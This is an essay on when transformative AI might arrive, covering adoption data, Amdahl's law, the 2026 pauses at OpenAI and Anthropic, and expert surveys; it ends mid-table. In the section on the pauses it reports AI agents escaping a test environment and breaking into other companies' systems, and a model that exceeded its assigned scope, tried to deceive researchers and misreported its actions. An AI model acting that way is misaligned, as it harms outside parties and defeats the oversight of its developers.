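In *AI 2027*, one company automates its own research while most of the world carries on as before. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that compares the scenario with its best-known critics' views, describes this as development "in relative isolation in a research lab". Actual AI research is also concentrated in a few companies.

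The small number of companies also makes them easier to control. When the White House wanted safety commitments in September 2026, it needed only six companies to sign. A government that wanted to stop the largest training runs would have far fewer places to inspect than one that wanted to stop people using AI at work.

The companies also depend on customers and investors to pay for the chips. If sales were disappointing, the companies would sooner reach the spending limit described earlier. Slow adoption of existing products could therefore delay new systems, even those used only inside the company.

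### Would a rival overtake a company that stopped?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These gaps limit how long one company can delay progress by stopping. If the leader halts for *d* months while its closest rival, *L* months behind, keeps going, the first system of a given ability is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *L* months.

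| Who stops | For how long | Gap to the next developer | Delay to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Six weeks | Three months | Six weeks |
| The leading company | One year | Three months | Three months |
| All American companies | One year | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Every developer | One year | None still working | One year |

The third row assumes that Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. If they couldn't, the delay would be longer.

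Competition can also make cautious companies hurry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was racing to get there first because it believed itself to be the only responsible AI laboratory (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads other companies to race too. Both are critics of Anthropic, but Amodei's own figures explain why a company would fear a long halt.

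### Do new firms replace slow ones?

Second Thoughts mentions early adopters that might out-compete cautious organisations: nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that disregard the rules as Uber disregarded taxi laws. This is plausible where customers can easily switch, as with most software, but much less so for a court, a public hospital or a tax office.

Two readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten described this difference from their own jobs in 2026. One leads a software team, where some tasks that used to take a week now take a one-hour meeting and two hours of supervised work by Claude. The other works for a state agency and had seen no change in 18 months, except that the agency was struggling to keep its existing software up to date. No start-up can take the agency's work away from it. Another reader pointed out that replacing a supplier takes time even in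 private business, because contracts last for years and switching is risky.

### Are governments too slow?

People who want strict regulation also think governments are moving too slowly. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress had to pause advanced AI development and that this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

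But slow regulation speeds up a technology only if companies may release it without permission. A new medicine is illegal to sell until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the medicine. Companies can usually release software without approval, but if a government required a licence before each large training run, slow licensing would hold AI back. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen under a government that is willing to prohibit first and work out the details later.

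### Building, using and spreading

An institution could delay the building of a system, its use inside the company that built it, or its diffusion through the economy. A law against large training runs would affect the building. A company rule that researchers may not use a new model for a month would affect internal use, while a hospital's caution affects only diffusion. The events that people forecast depend on these in different ways:

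| Event | Slower building | Limits on use inside AI companies | Slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, AGI, HLMI or full automation of labour | Delays it | Delay it only by slowing research | Delays it only by reducing revenue |
| Intelligence explosion | Delays it | Delay it directly | Delays it only by reducing revenue |
| Transformative AI | Delays it | Delay it only by slowing research | Delays it directly |
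| Singularity | Delays it | Probably delay it | May not delay it much |

Full automation of labour belongs in the first row because it concerns only what machines could do.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who writes Astral Codex Ten, has made separate forecasts for when AGI will be built and how quickly it will be adopted. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years, and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. A commenter multiplied the two 25 percent figures and got about a 6 percent chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2030.

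That is probably a little lower than Alexander's view implies, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread in two years. The multiplication also treats the two quantities as independent, but a system that needed very little setup might both arrive early and spread quickly. Still, Alexander, who worked on the best-known fast scenario, apparently thinks AI is unlikely to be doing most office work by 2030.

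### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case for slow change comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They include electricity and the internet among normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. As Second Thoughts explains, they divide progress into four stages:

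1. Invention: researchers find a new method, such as a better way of training a model.
2. Innovation: companies turn it into products for particular uses.
3. Adoption: people and firms choose to use the products.
4. Diffusion: organisations, laws and habits change to suit them.

Each stage depends on the one before, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the early stages also need information from the later ones, because developers learn what is wrong with a system when people use it. If this is generally true, no company can get far ahead of the rest of the economy by working alone.

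They compare two AI systems that improved through repeated practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about 20 years, and still did not offer trips on motorways or in snow when Second Thoughts reviewed the argument in 2025. A chess program can play millions of games without hurting anyone, but a car has to practise on real roads, where its mistakes are dangerous.

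AI developers also have limited access to valuable knowledge, because companies keep some of it secret and employees never write down much of the rest. New scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policies, and societies will not let AI developers run these as fast as they like.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that test scores make AI seem more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and hardly tests lawyers' daily work. Safety concerns also delay adoption. A sepsis-prediction tool made by the medical-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience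 will be slower to buy the next tool.

Their remaining arguments concern how powerful AI can become. They expect people to keep deciding what AI should do and checking that it does so, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also doubt that AI can greatly exceed trained people at tasks like forecasting elections, where much of the outcome is chance. Even if they are right about this, AGI wouldn't be delayed under most definitions, which only require a system to match people.

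The two sides disagree most about whether invention has to wait for diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest for programming, because a computer can check much of the work immediately and AI has become very good at it mainly through training inside companies. METR's report on Anthropic also suggests that a company can speed up its own research before most of the economy has changed. Their argument is stronger for less tidy work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, because no program can automatically check whether a client would be satisfied.

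Defenders of fast timelines reply that an AI that excels at programming may gain general skills, such as planning and noticing its own errors, that carry over to other work. They also expect AI to adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to reorganise around earlier technologies. Both replies depend on abilities that current systems only partly have. If AI develops them fully, past technologies will be a poor guide to how fast it spreads.

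### Why the slow parts set the pace

A rule from computer engineering shows how much a few slow steps can matter. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers, pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that they can share. The general formula, now called Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the steps that get faster, and *s* is how many times faster they become. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them at a desk and 20 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the desk work instantaneous, the project still takes 20 days, which is only five times faster.

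| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Whole process if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole process if that share becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

Extending AI from 80 to 90 percent of a process doubles the limit, from five times faster to ten.

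The law applies to a process whose steps stay the same, but people can change the steps. They may drop an unnecessary form or start many projects at once. A drug company with unlimited AI researchers could begin ten clinical trials instead of one. Each trial would take just as long, but the company might end up with ten times as many drugs.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can limit economic growth, however good machines become at the others. If an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions and AI takes over 80 percent of it for free, employers can move everyone into the remaining 20 percent. Output then rises fivefold and stops growing.

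A fivefold rise would still be enormous, but whether it counted as transformative AI would depend on how quickly it happened. The common test is a tenfold acceleration in growth, from 3 percent a year to roughly 30. A fivefold rise over six years would meet that test, but over 20 years it would amount to only about 8 percent a year. Slow diffusion could therefore keep AI from meeting the test, even on this optimistic assumption about what it can do.

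Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a much lower estimate. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of work, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on those tasks, productivity rises by roughly 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent, over the decade. His figures describe the AI of about 2023. They are a reasonable warning about how little a narrow tool can do for an economy, but they leave out the possibility that AI will become able to do most of the other work, which is what the forecasts for 2030 are about.

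### How fast are people adopting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Only 20 percent of adults had used personal computers three years after the first mass-market models appeared, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, which can be free.

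More recent figures show wider use of AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who conducted the 2024 survey, published an update through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2025. The figures for companies come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* and from US Census data that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
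|---|---|---|
| American adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024, revised) | 55% (August 2025) |
| Share of American working hours in which people use it | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) |
| American firms that use AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that are expanding their use of AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

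The share of firms using AI in the Census figures rose by half a percentage point a month. At that rate, 90 percent of firms would be using AI after about 11 more years. If the share instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, which it can't do for ever, it would reach 90 percent in under five years. Both dates fall after 2030, and a firm counts as a user in these figures even if AI does very little of its work. However, large companies are adopting AI faster than the average firm and employ far more people.

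The flat figure for profits may mean that companies haven't yet reorganised their work around AI, or that AI saves them less than they hoped. Research on software points to the bottlenecks that Amdahl's law would predict. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula gives a *p* of about 0.36, which would mean that coding had been only about a third of the work of releasing software. The estimate is rough because more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding.

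These data are good evidence against a complete transformation of the economy in the next year or two. They are much weaker evidence about when a company will build an automated coder, because programmers at AI companies adopted the tools long before most other workers.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the argument about rivals faced its first serious test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for safety reasons.

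| Measure | Length | Stated cause | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | In July, AI agents left a test environment and broke into other companies' systems | Over |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Over since 1 October |
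| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Permanent | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays training of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | A decision to raise security and alignment standards, with no incident | In force until January, possibly longer |
| Anthropic makes researchers wait before using a new model to build the next (November) | 14 days for each model | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | In force |

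Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests during the August pause but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold. The company restarted those runs on 28 August. In its own account, OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September OpenAI stopped more of its work than it had before, but for less time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences during the pause, then repaired the weaknesses they found. The models no longer had internet access when training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research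 had separately found other weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had expected to sell. The company had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's milder explanation, that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Customers got a better Astra two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, depending on when in October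 that would have been.

Before any of this happened, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to stop. It had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced that policy, and *Semafor* and *Transformer* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what one would expect from the argument about rivals.

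Yet Anthropic did slow down later in the year. In August the company said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In November it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

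The claim that no company will hold back was therefore wrong, but neither company has yet shown that it would stop for long enough to lose its place. None of the completed or planned halts is longer than the few months that separate the leading companies. Public investors may make a long pause harder to justify. Bloomberg notes that only days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as better than Anthropic's strongest model on one test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's shares later fell below their initial price.

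### How much progress did the pauses cost?

If the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles every four months, a complete halt of *t* months leaves it at 2^(−*t*/4) times what it would otherwise have been.

| Length of halt | Time horizon at the end, compared with no halt |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% shorter |
| Two weeks | 8% shorter |
| Six weeks | 21% shorter |
| 90 days | 40% shorter |
| One year | 87.5% shorter, or three doublings behind |

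If progress resumes at its old rate after a halt, every later milestone is delayed by the length of the halt. The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total, so they delayed the company's milestones by less than a month. The actual delay was probably shorter because some research continued, although a long interruption to a large run could add to the delay when the run restarts.

Forecasts differ in how long a delay would push them past 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder is November 2027, so every leading developer would have to stop for about three years to push it past the end of 2030. Eli Lifland's is January 2030, so a one-year halt would be enough, though that is still far longer than the pauses of 2026.

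Anthropic's 14-day waiting period instead slows the feedback loop in AI research. Researchers can still use the previous model during those two weeks, so the wait slows them little while each new model is only slightly better than the last. It slows them more if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. In an intelligence explosion, the wait would also set a minimum time for each cycle of the loop.

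Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter 14-day wait to competition and pressure from investors. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave it about a month to use each model on AI research before the next was ready, compared with more than three months under a 14-day wait. The 90-day wait could therefore remove much of the speed-up that METR measured, while the 14-day wait probably removes little. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait.

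### Pledges and government measures

Amodei made his first public case for slowing down on 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, but neither man promised to stop development.

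In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz reads these as the minimum Amodei wants in any effective law. No such law could affect a forecast until Congress passed it, and the administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. According to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, President Donald Trump has signed orders to limit regulation by individual states and lets intelligence agencies examine new models before release if the developers agree.

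The main federal measure is the White House accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

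On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee review its compliance. The January deadline falls four months after the signing, long enough for the time horizon to double once at the current rate. That supports the claim that rules lag behind releases, though four months is fast for a government. The published commitments would not stop a company from training a larger model, but they could delay one if an auditor found a serious problem and the company chose to act on it.

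Only an agreement between the United States and China could remove the fear that a foreign rival would take advantage of a pause. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

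VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honour it and still train more capable models as fast as they can. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He could change his mind after a serious accident, as governments have with other technologies. As of early December, though, neither country had agreed to slow AI development.

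## What do surveys of researchers and forecasters say?

The main surveys give dates well after 2030. A survey combines estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, who usually give no reasons, into one forecast. Most of the forecasts covered so far come from individuals and small teams, who argue for their dates from trends in computing power or test results.

AI Impacts, whose definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour appear earlier, has run the longest series of surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. The table below also includes an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which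 studies how well people predict events.

| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI / full automation of labour | 2061 / 2138 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 2060 / 2164 |
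| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | 2042 / 2098 |
| FRI | April–May 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Does not apply | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The oldest survey has the earliest date, probably because its event is the easiest.

None of these dates is for the singularity. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would do so within 30 years. Most researchers therefore expected any such speed-up to come well after HLMI.

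### How the dates have moved

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the end of 2024, it had moved another five years earlier.

Reports of these changes often overstate them by comparing expected waits, which shrink as time passes even if the expected date stays the same. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the forecast as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved only two years earlier. The Hungarian news site Portfolio similarly reports that the wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, a drop of 27 years, but the expected date moved 19 years earlier.

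The 13-year change is also odd compared with the answers to easier questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 specific tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The researchers apparently changed their minds much more about the distant goal than about the steps on the way to it. Grace and colleagues also invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but found no sign that this had much effect on the answers.

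### Who answers?

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

Because only 10 percent of the researchers responded, the result could differ considerably from the view of the whole group. The average respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042. If the other 90 percent would have averaged 30 percent, the figure for everyone would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 percent. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation and would probably have answered differently.

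Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who wrote the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about bias in the characteristics they could observe, but it can't rule out that people with certain opinions stayed away, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply.

The results also depend on who responds. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its contacts. These researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have the most reason to believe in them. Müller and Bostrom found a similar difference between groups, with a median of 2040 among respondents from AGI conferences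 and 2050 among those from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

### From three answers to a date

No respondent to the AI Impacts surveys draws a full forecast. The organisers construct one in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50.
2. A computer fits a smooth curve to the three points. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/θ). The program adjusts *k*, which sets the shape of the curve, and θ, which stretches it over more or fewer years.
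3. For each calendar year, the organisers average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves.
4. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

The three points in step 1 are the median answers about HLMI in 2023 when the survey asked people for years. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits them well. It gives 10 percent after 5 years, 50 percent after 20 and 88 percent after 50. It also gives a probability for every other year, including a 16 percent chance of HLMI within seven years, by 2030.

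In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of the fitted gamma curves were very poor fits, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always match three answers. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

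The method of averaging matters a great deal. Here are three invented respondents:

| Year | Anna | Ben | Clara | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1% | 5% | 60% | 22% | 5% |
| 2050 | 10% | 40% | 91% | 47% | 40% |
| 2100 | 30% | 96% | 99% | 75% | 96% |

The mean starts higher because Clara expects the event soon, and it ends lower because Anna doubts that it will happen this century. The median is not affected by how extreme their forecasts are. Adamczewski found that the mean gave more weight than the median to very early and very late dates for every milestone he checked.

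Neither is clearly right. Some statisticians prefer to convert each forecast to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, then multiply the odds together and take a root. This gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. If two forecasters say 10 percent and 1 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the odds method gives 3.2 percent. If the second forecaster says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05 percent, while the odds method gives 1.0 percent. But the odds method fails on the survey data, because many respondents gave chances of exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single zero makes the combined answer zero.

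Averaging years is even worse than averaging probabilities. When people estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour, their median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Adamczewski preferred the median and also combined the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation of labour), giving them equal weight. The same survey then gives quite different dates:

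| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated median for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The first column matters most for a forecast about 2030. Someone could cite this survey for a one-in-five chance of human-level AI by either 2031 or 2048.

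Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, so his date of 2073 shouldn't replace 2047 as the survey's result. He was much more confident that a summary should show how much respondents disagree. In the middle half of his combined forecasts, the chance of automation by 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 percent, and the other half fell outside that range.

The narrow band around the average in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much respondents disagreed. With more respondents, the band narrows even if they disagree just as much. Researchers may not know how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked a group of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10 percent said "a lot".

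### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts words every question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and fill in the number of years for each. The other half see dates, usually 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years from now, and fill in the probability for each.

The wording of the question changes the forecast considerably. In 2023, respondents who filled in years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, while those who filled in probabilities put it at 2057. A person with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both versions. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. The gap between the groups is larger than the widely noted change in the forecast from 2022 to 2023, although even the later group's date was earlier than the 2022 forecast.

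The effect also appears for single jobs. About 85 percent of respondents gave 2043 or earlier when asked for the year by which machines had a 50 percent chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's work. The median respondent said 50 percent when asked instead for the probability in 2043, so about half gave machines no better than an even chance by then.

Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate answers. The answers may differ because the years in the question act as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these cover the reasonable range and spread their probabilities over it, while someone with an empty box has to think of a number. But this doesn't show that people with the empty box forecast better.

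### Asking about tasks or occupations

Respondents expect machines to be able to do every task long before they can do every occupation, although the two events seem nearly the same. The gap between the two forecasts was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Sarma and colleagues discuss this gap as though AI Impacts had asked about machines that can do *most* professions as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom used that definition, while AI Impacts used a stricter one, so an easier definition can't explain the earlier date.

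The gap between tasks and occupations already appears in the raw answers, so fitting and averaging curves doesn't explain it either. Among respondents who gave years in the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Different respondents answered the two questions, so individual researchers were not necessarily contradicting themselves.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to several differences that might matter:

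- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation", and of mental work when they read "task".
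- They may have answered about when employers will actually replace workers, although both questions told them to consider only what is feasible.

The assumption about disruption probably doesn't explain the gap between the two forecasts. Among people who filled in probabilities in 2023, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7 percent for tasks and 12.3 percent for occupations. If the two events are the same and only the assumption separates them, the chance that science continues undisrupted can be no higher than 12.3/34.7, or 35 percent. Researchers would have to see at least a 65 percent chance of major disruption to science within 20 years, and nothing suggests that they do.

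Physical work is not a convincing explanation either. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers was computing and mathematical jobs, with 91. Another 77 were in the sciences, 56 in healthcare and 49 in management. If robotics had been their main concern, we would expect more manual jobs, such as plumbing, and fewer mathematical ones.

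The earlier questions and the confusion with adoption are therefore the more likely explanations. Someone who has just chosen the hardest job they can imagine will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical tasks. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the questions about particular jobs for half the respondents. According to Portfolio, the cause was still unclear after the 2024 survey.

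Most writers mention only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. This was one of his reasons for combining the questions. Combining them is fair if both questions measure the same belief, but if many respondents misread the question about occupations as one about adoption, it mixes a good measurement with a bad one.

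### The expert panel of 2026

The FRI's more recent survey, from April and May 2026, draws on a standing panel of experts, so the institute can ask the same people new questions as AI develops. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. The institute also puts its questions to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in scored tournaments.

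Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, an AI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The desk-work machine in the earlier example would qualify only if it was better than at least 90% of lawyers, 90% of accountants, and 90% of the people in every other desk job.

The institute asked when most of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than asking directly when such a system will exist. This avoids having to write a precise test years in advance, and it lets the panel decide the answer. However, the forecast then depends partly on how quickly the panellists are convinced. They could take a year or more to agree about a system that already met the definition, particularly if its maker kept it inside the company. An impressive product could also persuade them too early. The public disagreement of 2026 over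 whether AGI had already arrived suggests that agreement will be slow.

In June 2026, the FRI reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date for agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has a median probability of 80 percent. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the unconditional median is later. Another 40 percent lies between 2050 and 2100. If that were spread evenly, at 0.8 points a year, the total would reach 50 percent in about 2063, or somewhat sooner if the earlier years are more likely than the later ones. The calculation is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not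 have the median answer to the other.

The separate question about 2100 does have an advantage over AI Impacts' method, which uses a gamma curve. Such a curve always rises to 100 percent eventually, so it can't represent a belief that AGI has a 20 percent chance of never arriving. It can only approximate that belief with very late dates.

The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, which is surprising. The panel answered more than a year afterwards, when AI was much better, and its definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes. Both differences should have made its date earlier. The need for agreement may explain some of the gap, and so may the panel's membership, since economists and policy specialists may expect slower change than AI researchers do. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell.

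The panel's other answers suggest large effects within a few decades, but not an upheaval by 2030. In Portfolio, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, while members of the public expected 10 percent. Bick, Blandin and Deming measured 5.7 percent in August 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be an enormous change, though perhaps smaller than the industrial revolution, which is the standard for transformative AI.

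These experts disagree as widely as AI Impacts' respondents. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus updates its combined forecast continuously, so it reacts to news much faster than a survey that takes 21 months to publish. Its two best-known questions about AGI each require one system to pass four tests. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecasters gave these medians:

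| Question | What one system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
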